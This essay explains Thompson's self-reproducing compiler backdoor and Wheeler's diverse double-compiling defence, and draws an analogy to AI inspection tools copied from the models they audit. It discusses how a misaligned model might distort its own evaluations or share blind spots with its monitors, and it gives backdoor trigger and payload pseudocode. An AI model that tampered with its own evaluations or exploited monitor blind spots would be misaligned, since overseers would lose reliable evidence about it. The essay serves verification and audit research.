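# The Trusting-Trust Attack, Diverse Double-Compiling and the Trustworthiness of AI Inspection Tools

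## Compilers, neural networks and the problem of the inspecting tool

A trusting-trust attack hides a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates the source code programmers write into a form a computer can run. The backdoor exists only in the compiler's machine-readable form. It reinserts itself whenever someone uses the compiler to rebuild itself from clean source code, so reading the source code never reveals it. Ken Thompson made the attack famous in 1984. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds the compiler by way of a second compiler and compares the result with the original bit for bit. The same difficulty can arise outside computer security when people have to inspect something with a tool that it produced, and researchers who examine the insides of AI models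 are often in that position.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such instrument, which turns a language model's internal numbers into English sentences. Anthropic, the AI company that built it, used it in audits of two of its own models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, before deploying them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the part that writes the sentences begins as a copy of the model under audit, as does a second part, which turns the sentences back into numbers so that the training process can score them. The tool did produce findings in those audits. But if an auditor reads thousands of these sentences about some later model and finds nothing worrying, there may be nothing to find, or the model may have a fault that the copy shares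 and that prevents the copy from revealing it.

Engineers can also use a model to build the software that tests it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, highlights a passage in which the company reports using the model, under time pressure, to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. Anthropic itself acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, might interfere with the measurements.

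In both cases, a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be if the inspecting tool came from a different source, and it is hard to say how much weaker. Neither case shows that anything went wrong.

### Source code, executables and compilers

The problem is much more clear-cut for compilers than for neural networks. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and an executable is the machine-readable version, which a computer can run directly. A compiler translates source code into an executable. The compiler is itself an executable, which another compiler translated from source code that somebody wrote.

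Wheeler also defines correct translation. An executable corresponds to its source code if and only if running it always produces the behaviour that the source code specifies, provided that the machine and the underlying software work correctly. An executable that does not correspond to its supposed source code is corrupted, whether by accident or by design. For example, two good compilers will almost certainly produce different files from a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, but each file has to print 4 whenever it runs. A file that prints 4 on every day of the year except one is corrupted, and reading the source code will not reveal this.

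Reviewers still read source code because large programs are practical to read only in that form. An optimising compiler rearranges a program so heavily that its output is very hard to match to the source code, and Wheeler considers it infeasible to review the executables of industrial compilers thoroughly and repeatedly. A security review of source code therefore depends on an assumption about the compiler, which the reviewer has not inspected.

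Many widely used compilers compile their own source code, a practice called bootstrapping. *What Bootstrapping does*, a chapter of the Rust developers' guide, describes the usual form, in which an older version of the compiler compiles a newer one. Bootstrapping is a serious test of a compiler, because a compiler is a large and demanding program. And when a new version produces faster code, compiling that version with itself makes the compiler faster too.

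The compiler for the programming language Go has an unusually clear lineage. Its developers moved it from C to Go, and the *Go 1.5 Bootstrap Plan* acknowledged that, as a result, nobody can build Go's tools from source code without already having a working set of them. According to Go's notes on its build program, the build for version 1.26 first compiles the source code with the executable of version 1.24.6, then uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again. Version 1.24 needs a compiler of at least version 1.22, so 1.22, 1.24 and 1.26 make three generations. The requirements in Go's *Installing Go from source* trace the lineage to earlier versions.

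| Source code to compile | Oldest compiler that Go's instructions call for |
| --- | --- |
| Go 1.26 | Go 1.24.6 |
| Go 1.24 | Go 1.22 |
| Go 1.22 | Go 1.20 |
| Go 1.20 | Go 1.17 |
| Go 1.17 | Go 1.4 |
| Go 1.4 | a C compiler |

Suppose a reviewer reads every line of the source code of Go 1.26 and finds it clean. The executable on the reviewer's disk was still compiled by the Go 1.24.6 executable, which the reviewer has not read. The reviewer can read the source code of 1.24.6 too, but an earlier version's executable compiled that. Each step back adds more source code to read and still leaves an unread executable. Go 1.4 is compiled by whichever C compiler the builder has. This is often GCC, which by default compiles itself in three stages. According to its installation instructions, only GCC can build some parts of GCC. Rust's compiler descends from one written in OCaml, but the project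 abandoned that compiler long ago, and the normal build now starts by downloading the executable of a recent beta release.

Wheeler calls the compiler that produced a given compiler its parent. After the second pass in Go's build, the parent of version 1.26 has the same source code as 1.26 itself, an arrangement Wheeler calls self-parenting.

Recompiling a compiler with itself can reveal accidental errors. GCC's build compares the results of its second and third stages, and a mismatch normally means that the second-stage compiler has made an error. But Wheeler points out that a maliciously corrupted compiler can pass this kind of test, because both of the results being compared derive from it.

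### Weights, activations and copies

A neural network has no equally clear equivalent of source code. It is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The code that uses the weights is short and readable, but specifies little more than the order of multiplications and additions. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute new lists from the previous ones, and the numbers in these new lists are called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the input. If a text has *n* tokens and each list has *d* numbers, each layer produces an *n* × *d* table of activations.

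Training sets a neural network's weights, usually starting from random numbers. The training program runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a very large number of times. Loosely, the training data and the training program are the source code, training is the compiling, and the weights are the executable. The comparison is useful but limited, because Wheeler's definition of correspondence requires source code that specifies behaviour, and training text does not specify what the network should do with a sentence that is not in the text. So even after an entirely honest training run, nobody can check the weights against a specification in the way the definition requires.

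Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights, usually with a smaller and narrower set of examples. Since the weights are a file, anyone who has them can copy a model exactly and fine-tune the copy for a different job. This takes far less computation than training from random weights, because the copy can already handle language. A copy is presumably also well suited to interpreting the original model's activations, because it already computes with the same kind of activations.

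How much of the original model survives fine-tuning depends on the method. A common one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the fine-tuned copy uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is small. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers and the addition 131,072, which is less than one per cent of that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies inspecting tools that are LoRA copies of the models whose activations they interpret. Anything odd in the original weights is still in such a copy, and the addition may or may not happen to cancel it.

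### What the inspecting tools do

Most of the inspection tools discussed here take a model's activations as input. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from the activations, such as whether the model's answer is correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) takes this example from earlier work. A dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and someone then has to work out what each direction represents. A reader is a language model that learns to describe another model's activations in words. The two main kinds of reader are natural language autoencoders, the tools used in Anthropic's audits, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations.

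These inspection tools all depend on the model they inspect. Researchers fit probes and dictionaries to its activations. They train reader models on its activations too, often starting from its weights. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the activations of one model, then used it to audit either that model or fine-tuned variants of it, with no extra training on the variants. When the target is a variant, it and the oracle both descend from the same weights.

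A compiler can pass a fault to its successor because the executable of one generation produces the executable of the next, and can insert code that appears in no source. It is much less obvious whether a trained inspection tool inherits faults from the network it inspects. A fine-tuned copy of that network starts with all of its weights, but fine-tuning changes how it behaves, so a hidden behaviour might survive, fade, or leave only a blind spot for the subject it concerned. A probe takes none of the network's weights, but it could still miss the fault if the activations it was trained on held no usable trace of it.

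A second tool may not reveal a fault that the first has inherited. In diverse double-compiling, the second compiler is useful partly because the procedure ends by checking whether two files are identical, which requires no judgement. Two tools that describe the same activation will seldom use the same words, so a difference between their descriptions doesn't show that either is wrong. The tools may also agree because they share an origin. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, argues that because the company's evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A fault or origin that makes several tools fail together is called a common cause, and adding more tools that share it doesn't remove it.

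### Trusted and trustworthy

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* distinguishes between trusted and trustworthy tools. A tool is trusted if someone relies on it, and trustworthy if there is evidence that it deserves to be relied on. Wheeler notes that the second compiler in the procedure is trusted by definition, since whoever runs the check relies on its results, so they should take care to choose a trustworthy one. He accepts that everyone has to trust somebody, and identifies the problem as the lack of a practical way to verify independently that an executable corresponded to its source code.

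The evidence only has to justify trusting the second tool for this check. In the dissertation, Wheeler gives "trusted" a narrower and more demanding meaning than on the web page: a trusted compiler is one for which there is justified confidence that no hidden code in it affects the check. Such code has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then performs. A trusted compiler may be slow, have defects or even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor's trigger and payload do not affect the check. This is far easier to justify than a claim that the compiler contains no malicious code.

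It also seems right to judge a reader by whether it can be trusted for a particular job. Anthropic warns that its tool's output sometimes includes details that are not in the text the model was processing, and that it may contain similar mistakes about the model's internal reasoning, which are harder to catch. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to corroborate a finding by independent methods before they fully rely on it. This is a sensible way to use a tool that is useful for finding where to look, but an auditor who sees nothing suspicious in the reader's output has nothing to corroborate. Calling the model clean on that basis means trusting the reader for a different job, which requires evidence that it would have detected the fault.

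## The compiler backdoor, 1974 to 1984

### The Multics evaluation

Paul Karger and Roger Schell gave the first public description of a compiler backdoor that maintains itself, in a few lines of a US Air Force report from June 1974. They belonged to a team that had tried to break into Multics, an operating system that let many people use one computer at the same time. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share such a machine. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Multics developer Tom Van Vleck recalls a meeting at which the team produced his password on a slip of paper.

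The report called a backdoor a trap door. An intruder could add one by patching an executable directly, and the source code would not show it. But recompiling that part of the system would erase the patch, so a cautious customer could recompile everything. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) explains that the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, the manufacturer, to hand over the source code for this purpose.

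A corrupted compiler would defeat that precaution. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022) reproduces the passage, in which Karger and Schell write that an intruder could make the compiler detect when it was compiling part of the core and add a backdoor to the executable. The compiler could do the same to itself whenever someone recompiled it. Karger and Schell thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler backdoors, still very little for a foreign intelligence service.

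They described this backdoor without building one. They did plant an ordinary backdoor in the Multics development system at MIT, and confirmed that Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon's machine. They left it one instruction short of usable, so it was harmless. Their report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an odd error came up during an audit at General Motors. So by the mid-1970s there was good evidence that a manufacturer could unknowingly distribute a backdoor, but no working example of one that reproduced itself.

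Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, supplied the example. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he credits the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asks readers for the reference. Karger and Schell sent a copy, and Thompson corrected the citation in a reprint. The report already contained both halves of the attack, recognising a target and recognising the compiler. Thompson added a working program and a three-stage explanation of how a compiler can contain code that its source code lacks. He gave the explanation in October 1983, in a lecture accepting the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize.

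### A program that prints itself

The first stage is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code, an exercise that Thompson and his fellow students used to set one another. The obvious approach, quoting the source in a print command, fails because the source includes the quotation, so the quotation would have to contain itself, and so on without end.

The solution is to store most of the program's text once, as data, and use it twice. The Go developer Russ Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives a one-line example in the language Python:

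```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half of the line stores a template under the name `s`. The second half prints the template, replacing `%r` with the template itself in quotation marks. (In a Python template, `%%` stands for a single per cent sign.) The output is the same line, character for character.

Thompson's attack relied on two properties of self-reproducing programs. They are easy for another program to write, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest of their code. The extra material in his example was a harmless comment, but it could also be a backdoor.

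### A compiler that "knows" what its source does not state

The second stage concerns the C compiler, which is written in C. A C programmer types the two characters `\n` to put a new line in a piece of text, and the compiler has to replace them with the number that stands for a new line, which is 10 in the common ASCII code. Slightly simplified, the compiler's source code does this as follows:

```
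if (c == 'n') return '\n';
```

This line of source code defines the newline character as itself, without giving its numeric code, 10. It works only because the executable that compiles it already contains that number and copies it into the new executable.

Thompson then supposes that somebody wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The equivalent line produces an error, because the existing compiler has no number for `\v`. So the programmer has to write the number into the source code once:

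```
if (c == 'v') return 11;       compile this and install the result
if (c == 'v') return '\v';     after that, this line is enough
```

From then on, each generation of the compiler passes the 11 to the next. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. It is harmless and convenient, but the 11 isn't in the current source code, so someone who reads all of that code can't work out what `\v` means. A set of instructions can travel from one executable to the next in the same way.

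### The two-part backdoor

In the third stage, Thompson alters the compiler so that it mistranslates one particular program. He chose `login`, which checks passwords when people sign in to Unix. The altered compiler recognises the source code of `login` and adds code that accepts a second, fixed password for any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice the alteration, so Thompson adds another one, which recognises the compiler:

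```
compile(source):
    if source contains the password check from login:
        add code that also accepts the fixed password
    if source contains certain lines of the compiler:
        add both of these tests
    translate source into an executable
```

The second test depends on the trick from the first stage, because the text it adds has to include its own text. Once the attacker has compiled this version, the malicious source code has done its work:

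```
clean   = the honest source code of the compiler
altered = clean + the two tests
C0      = an honest executable of the compiler

C1 = the result when C0 compiles altered    (contains the tests)
     now delete altered
C2 = the result when C1 compiles clean      (contains the tests)
C3 = the result when C2 compiles clean      (contains the tests)
```

C1 receives clean source code, but its second test matches, so it adds the two tests before translating. It therefore translates the same altered source code that the attacker deleted. C1 contains a copy of that text and puts another copy inside C2, so deleting the file removed only the evidence. C0 would still turn the clean source code into a clean compiler, but once the attacker has installed C1 as the official compiler, its users may no longer have C0.

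Cox ran Thompson's original code on an emulator of Sixth Edition Unix. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the corrupted one 12,918. When Cox compiled the clean source code with the corrupted compiler, the result was again 12,918 bytes. He then rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source and signed in as the system administrator with Thompson's fixed password, "codenih".

### Triggers, payloads and fragility

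In Wheeler's terms, each of the two tests is a trigger and the code it adds is a payload. This kind of attack needs at least two triggers, one for a target useful to the attacker and one for the compiler, so that the attack survives recompilation. It also depends on the victims not noticing.

Wheeler calls the attack's susceptibility to failure "fragility". A trigger may fire on the wrong program, which could expose the attack, or fail to fire on the right one. The payload may also stop working if the program around it changes. The most serious failure for the attacker is when the trigger meant to recognize the compiler doesn't fire, because the next recompilation then produces a clean compiler.

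The triggers in Thompson's code are narrow. The backdoor works in the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that reads source code line by line. It finds `login` by a single line, `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, which encrypts the user's typed password. To find the compiler, it looks for three lines in a fixed order, because one of them, `while(getline()) {`, could easily occur in other programs. A maintainer who renamed `pwbuf` would have unknowingly removed the backdoor from the next compiled version of `login`. Cox also found that the code could not have reproduced itself in Fifth Edition Unix, released in June 1974, because that edition's preprocessor worked only on files that began with the character `#`, and the compiler's source file did not.

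Dennis Ritchie, who created C and worked closely with Thompson, described the backdoor in an online message, *Joy of reproduction* (Ritchie, 1982), a year before the lecture. Some people at the time thought the story was implausible. In *Need trojan horse info* (Muuss, 1983), Mike Muuss took it for "a clever ruse" because many sites modified `login`, which would probably break whatever the backdoor used to find its place.

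Wheeler replies that an attacker can include many narrow triggers, aimed at different parts of the compiler and at different target programs. If one of them survives, the attacker may be able to get back in and install new ones. A malfunctioning payload may look like an ordinary compiler defect, which programmers work around. The reply seems right but incomplete, because each extra trigger also gives the victims another chance to notice something. Extra triggers also do little against a complete rewrite, which could remove all the lines they match at once.

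The attacker has to foresee what people will use the tool on, because the triggers built into C1 have to match source code that other people will write later. For a compiler this is fairly easy, because the next version usually resembles the last one, and its developers will probably compile it with the version they have. It is much harder for a program that nobody has thought of yet. An attacker could avoid the problem by altering every program the compiler handles, but somebody would probably notice a payload that turned up everywhere. So a corrupted tool is most dangerous on material that the attacker expected, and a defender gains some protection by choosing material, or a second tool, after the attack is in place.

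### Corrupting the tools of inspection

Someone who distrusts the source code can instead examine the executable with a disassembler, a program that prints an executable's instructions in readable form. But a disassembler is also an executable, and if the corrupted compiler produced it, a third trigger could have added a payload that leaves the backdoor out of the printout. NYU's *Class 25 CS 202* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the attack, states that whether disassembly would reveal the attack "depends on whether the disassembler was also bugged".

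The same trick works on a debugger, or on any other program that displays the contents of executables, but it requires more foresight than the attack on `login`. The compiler needs a trigger that recognises the inspection tool's source code. The tool then needs its own trigger to recognise executables that contain malicious code when somebody inspects them, because a disassembler that left instructions out of every printout would soon look broken. The attacker also has to anticipate every tool that an inspector might use, even the command that lists file sizes.

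It is unclear whether Thompson went this far. Wheeler's dissertation reports that Thompson's demonstration corrupted the disassembler too, and Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) says the same. The lecture doesn't mention it, and the code that Cox published targets only `login` and the compiler, but Thompson didn't keep the exact version that his victims had, so the published code doesn't settle the matter. In *Thompson trojan put into practice* (2021), John Linderman remembers a colleague, Larry Wehr, examining the compiler with `nm`, a tool that lists the names of the subroutines an executable uses, and finding one that appeared nowhere in the source code. If Linderman's memory is accurate, at least one inspection tool, `nm`, had not been corrupted.

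The published code does contain a simpler way of hiding the backdoor. A user could ask the compiler to print the preprocessor's output instead of building an executable, and the added lines would have been visible there. Thompson's code checks for this request and adds nothing if it finds one.

### The compiler that grew

Thompson built the backdoor long before he lectured about it. Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, so it followed the Air Force report by a year at most. Thompson tried it out in a controlled trial on the system of another Bell Labs group, known as PWB. *Thompson trojan put into practice* (McIlroy, 2021) reports that somebody at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and took it. Thompson has said that he arranged for the compiler to be stolen, and then watched to see whether anyone would find the backdoor.

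Thompson (2021) writes in *Thompson trojan put into practice* that PWB's programmers recompiled the compiler and it came out one byte larger. When they recompiled it again, it grew by another byte. They then experimented until they broke the part that reproduced itself, and Thompson is not sure that they ever understood what was happening. "The extra byte was my bug," he adds. The bug added another zero to the end of the stored text in each generation. Cox points out that the executable can't have grown by exactly one byte each time, because Sixth Edition Unix rounded its size up to an even number. It must have grown by two bytes at every second recompilation.

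Accounts of how the backdoor ended differ. Ritchie, writing less than a decade afterwards, says it lasted several months, until someone copied a clean preprocessor from another system. Earlier NYU notes quote a different version from Cox, in which the programmers built the compiler from a printed listing of its instructions. In this version, the backdoor switched itself off whenever the compiler produced such a listing, to avoid inspection, so the rebuilt compiler was clean. Wheeler wrote in 2009 that nobody ever detected the attack. He has since corrected this on his web page, saying that he knows of no evidence that anyone recognised it as an attack, but that it did eventually fail.

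The trial is not very reassuring, because the triggers worked and an unrelated mistake in the payload drew attention to the compiler. Wheeler notes that an attacker can easily catch such a mistake in advance by recompiling the corrupted compiler and checking that it stays the same. The corrected code passes this check. In Cox's run, the first two corrupted generations differed only because each contained the name of its source file, and the third was identical to the second.

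The code became public after Thompson told a Linux conference in March 2023 that he had been waiting since the lecture for someone to ask for it, and that nobody had. Cox saw the recording in September, asked, and received a file called `nih.a`, for "not invented here". Another copy had gone unnoticed among old tapes that Ritchie gave to a Unix archive in 1997. The attack consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares them. Cox had imagined that it analysed the compiler's internal representation of a program, but it simply inserts text as the compiler reads the source code. Cox also wrote a similar backdoor for the current Go compiler, and it survived a rebuild from clean source code.

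### Trusting people or checking executables

Thompson concludes that nobody can trust code they did not totally create themselves, "especially code from companies that employ people like me". He used the compiler as his example, but says that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode would have worked too, and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels. A line under the lecture's title reads, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." Thompson ends by urging that breaking into a computer should carry the same social stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house.

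Trusting the people who write and maintain software isn't enough to rule out this kind of backdoor. In Thompson's example, the author of `login` is honest, and so is anyone who maintains the compiler's clean source code after the attack, yet they all distribute the backdoor. A user would have to trust everyone who ever had the chance to tamper with any compiler in the chain, including people whose names nobody recorded. PWB's programmers got their compiler from colleagues in the same laboratory, who presumably seemed as trustworthy as anyone.

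Wheeler sees the lack of independent verification as the real problem, and points out that Thompson called the lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" rather than "Reflections on Trust". Other ways of planting malicious code can do as much damage, and Cox thinks many of them are far easier, but there were known methods for detecting them. Recompiling the source code can expose a malicious executable that someone has swapped in, and a reviewer can in principle find an attack hidden in the source code. Both methods rely on the compiler being uncompromised, and there was no practical way to check that it was.

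Muuss's message, written a month before the lecture, ends with a "pop quiz" that challenges readers to design tests proving that the preprocessor does not contain the sabotage. Compiling sample programs can't prove this, because the tester would find a trigger only by luck. Compiling the compiler's own source code is sure to set off a trigger, but the tester can recognize the resulting executable as wrong only by comparing it with a correct one. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to produce the correct executable.

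## Diverse double-compiling, 1998 to 2009

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests a suspect compiler by compiling its source code twice. The tester first compiles the source code with another compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The file this produces should be identical to the suspect executable. Comparing the executable with the result of the first compilation would reveal little, because two good compilers seldom produce the same file.

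### From a mailing list to a dissertation

The programmer Henry Spencer described the idea in a few sentences on a mailing list about open-source software in November 1998. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) traces it to a 1970 book by William McKeeman, James Horning and David Wortman, which included an exercise for finding ordinary compiler defects. Spencer didn't pursue the idea and, according to Wheeler, eventually forgot about it.

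Other proposals had come close to DDC. In November 1984, soon after Thompson's lecture appeared in print, Steve Draper suggested cleaning a compiler by compiling its source code with a different or "paraphrased" compiler, and then compiling it again. Similar proposals followed in 1988, 2000 and 2003. They all required users to rebuild their compilers before using them, and none pointed out that the rebuilt compiler could be bit-for-bit identical to the original. Wheeler considers being able to check for an identical copy a major advantage of DDC. No general procedure can decide whether two different executables always behave alike, but checking whether two files are the same is easy. An outsider can also run the check after a compiler's release, without any change to the way the supplier builds or ships it.

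For several years nobody seems to have tried it. In April 2004 a contributor to GCC's mailing list said they knew of no ongoing effort, and another answered, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler named the technique, and his 2005 paper gave the first detailed description, an informal justification and a trial on a small C compiler. Like Spencer's post, the paper dealt only with compilers that compile their own source code. His 2009 dissertation extended DDC to compilers built by a different compiler and replaced the informal justification with formal proofs. It also reported trials on GCC and on a compiler known to be malicious.

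### The procedure and the regeneration check

Suppose a supplier publishes a compiler's executable, cA, along with its source code, sA, and states which compiler produced it. That compiler is the parent, cP, and its source code is sP. The tester also needs a trusted compiler, cT, that can compile sP. If c(s, x) stands for the executable that results when compiler x compiles source code s, the supplier's claim and the test are as follows:

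```
the claim:   cA = c(sA, cP)

the test:    stage1 = c(sP, cT)
             stage2 = c(sA, stage1)
             compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit
```

The tester never runs cA and uses it only in the comparison at the end, so code hidden in it cannot run during the test.

Wheeler strongly recommends running a regeneration check before DDC, in which the tester repeats the process that supposedly produced cA and sees whether it produces cA again. For a compiler that compiled itself, this means checking that c(sA, cA) equals cA. The check serves as a control. If it fails, the tester is probably missing some detail of the original build, or the compiler's output varies between runs, and DDC would then fail for the same reason. A corrupted compiler can pass the check, as the example below shows.

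### A worked example

To see why stage2 has to match, it helps to write each executable as a pair: what it does, and whose code style it is in. Code style here means all the choices a compiler makes when several sequences of instructions would do the same job. One compiler may store a small number in one byte where another uses four, for example. These choices depend on what the compiler does, and the style of the compiler's own instructions makes no difference to them. So there is one simple rule:

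```
a compiler that behaves as X, in any code style,
turns the source code of Y into (Y, X)
```

Take a compiler A that compiled itself, so that sP and sA are the same source code, and a trusted compiler T, whose own code style doesn't matter:

```
cT     = (T, any style)
stage1 = c(sA, cT)     = (A, T)
stage2 = c(sA, stage1) = (A, A)

cA     = c(sA, cA)     = (A, A)
```

The executables stage1 and cA do the same things, but T generated the instructions in stage1, so the files differ. They may not run on the same kind of processor. In an example from Wheeler's 2005 paper, A produces code for the x86 processors found in ordinary PCs, while T produces code for Motorola's older 68000 family, so stage1 runs only on a 68000 machine. But stage1 is still compiler A, so when it compiles sA it generates x86 code the same way A always does, and the result has to be identical to cA.

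DDC doesn't require two different compilers to produce identical output, though people often object that they won't. Wheeler lists this objection among the misconceptions that are especially hard to shake. The tester doesn't compare T's output, stage1, with anything. The files that must match are stage2 and cA, both produced by compilers that behave like A. A misprint in the 2005 paper may have added to the confusion by including T's output, instead of the output of the regeneration check, among the files that should be identical.

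The same notation works for a compiler with a different parent, P. The claimed history gives cA = (A, P). In the test, stage1 = (P, T) and stage2 = (A, P), so stage2 should again match cA. This more general form can handle a C compiler written in Java and a Java compiler written in C, each used to build the other. The tester picks one to check and breaks the loop with a trusted compiler.

Suppose an attacker has replaced A with M, which behaves like A except that it carries a trusting-trust attack. When M compiles the clean source code sA, it inserts the attack, producing another M in A's code style. The table compares a clean compiler with two versions of this attack.

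| Situation | Executable under test | Regeneration check | stage1 | stage2 | DDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is clean, T is clean | (A, A) | produces (A, A), passes | (A, T) | (A, A) | match |
| M has replaced A, T is clean | (M, A) | produces (M, A), passes | (A, T) | (A, A) | mismatch |
| M has replaced A, T carries the same attack | (M, A) | produces (M, A), passes | (M, T) | (M, A) | match |

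The regeneration check can't expose M, because M does the compiling and reinserts the attack. DDC exposes M when T is clean, because M never runs and nothing else in the test would insert the attack. In the last row, T recognises A's source code and inserts the attack into stage1. When stage1 compiles the same source, it inserts the attack again, this time in A's code style, and the result is the corrupted file the tester was meant to find.

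DDC fails in this way only if the attack in T has exactly the same effect on A as the attack in M. If T inserted a different backdoor, stage2 would contain that backdoor and would not match. If T attacked only other programs, stage2 would be clean and would not match either. So an attacker has to corrupt a compiler that the tester may not have chosen yet, and give it an attack that produces the same bits.

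Even a tester who trusts T has reasons not to use it for everything. Wheeler points out that T may lack features ordinary users need, since DDC only requires it to compile one program. More importantly, a user who relied on T alone would be as exposed to an attack on T as they had been to an attack on A. With DDC, the attacker has to corrupt both A and T, and if the tester repeats the check with several trusted compilers, the attacker has to corrupt all of them.

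### The three proofs

The worked example assumes several things, including that T translates A's source code correctly. Wheeler stated these assumptions in first-order logic, a formal language for reasoning about objects and their properties, and used Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, to derive three conclusions from them. A separate program, Ivy, checked every step. Another, Mace4, confirmed that each set of assumptions is consistent. This matters because any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

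The main proof shows that if stage2 equals cA, then cA corresponds to sA, meaning that it does exactly what sA specifies. Apart from definitions, it assumes only that the trusted compiler translates sP accurately and that sP, when accurately translated, produces a compiler that translates sA accurately. It follows that stage1 translates sA accurately, so stage2 corresponds to sA. If cA is identical to stage2, it also corresponds to sA, regardless of where cA came from.

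The result would be of little practical use if honest compilers usually failed the test, so Wheeler also proves that an honest build always gives a match. This takes more assumptions:

- The trusted compiler translates sP accurately.
- The parent's executable, cP, corresponds to sP.
- Somebody really did produce cA by compiling sA with cP.
- The compiler that sP describes is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA, meaning that it gives the same output every time and on each of the machines involved.

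Under these assumptions, stage1 and cP are compiled from the same source code, sP, so they must produce the same output when given the same input, sA. The parent compiler doesn't have to be correct. If a mistake in sP causes sA to be miscompiled, stage1 and cP will miscompile it identically, and their outputs will still match.

The remaining proof concerns the assumption that cP corresponds to sP. Wheeler shows that this holds if cP came from a grandparent compiler that translated sP accurately, a condition that may be easier to establish. He had planned only one proof, but while trying to formalise it he realised that he needed three.

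### Determinism, a shared language and an honest machine

A deterministic compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A compiler can fail to do this if, for example, it uses random numbers to choose between optimisations, or orders its output according to where data is stored in memory. Wheeler mentions a report that some versions of the Java compiler javac did the latter. Many files also contain the time of compilation. These problems are usually manageable, because compiler developers want repeatable output for their own testing. GCC, for instance, lets users fix the starting value of its random number generator. A tester can check for these problems by compiling the same file twice and comparing the results.

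Only the parent compiler has to be deterministic. The trusted compiler could produce a different stage1 on each run, and as long as each one was an accurate translation of sP, they would all produce the same stage2.

The trusted compiler must also interpret sP as its author intended. This rules out using a Java compiler on C source code, but even two C compilers can disagree, because the language standard doesn't specify everything. Wheeler gives the example of a short program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. C guarantees only that ordinary integers work within a 16-bit range, which ends at 32,767. If a user enters 5, the program prints 6 whichever correct compiler built it, but if the user enters 2,147,483,648, the output may differ between compilers even when all of them are correct. If sP relies on behavior that the standard doesn't specify, the trusted compiler has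 to handle it in the way sP requires. It doesn't have to support features that sP doesn't use.

The computers and other programs used in the test must also be trustworthy, including the program that compares the files. A compromised operating system could run a corrupted compiler but supply a clean copy whenever another program read the file, so the comparison would succeed without checking the compiler that actually runs. Wheeler's remedy is to shut the system down and copy the compiler directly from its storage. The tester can also treat parts of the operating system as part of the "compiler", provided their source code is available, and use DDC on all of it together.

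Prover9 and Ivy together leave little doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. *Dissertation Errata for "Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling"* (Wheeler, 2019) lists only minor corrections, none of which affects the proofs. But no theorem prover can establish that the assumptions are true of a particular compiler on a particular machine. One assumption, that the trusted compiler translates sP accurately, fails in the last row of the table. Wheeler acknowledges that passing the test is more like a legal proof than a mathematical one unless somebody has formally verified the trusted compiler and the machine it runs on.

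### What a match or a mismatch establishes

A match establishes that the executable does what its source code specifies, so reviewers can rely on the source code as an accurate description of the program they will run, but the source code itself may still be harmful. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry calls, which can report on a program's use, to the programs it compiled. Wheeler cites this as an example of what DDC typically wouldn't detect. If the compiler's source code includes the instructions to add such calls, an executable that adds them still corresponds to its source code.

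A match also doesn't show that the source code correctly implements its programming language. It applies only to the file the tester examined, and somebody could distribute a corrupted executable under the same name. Wheeler therefore suggests publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, for the executable and source code that passed.

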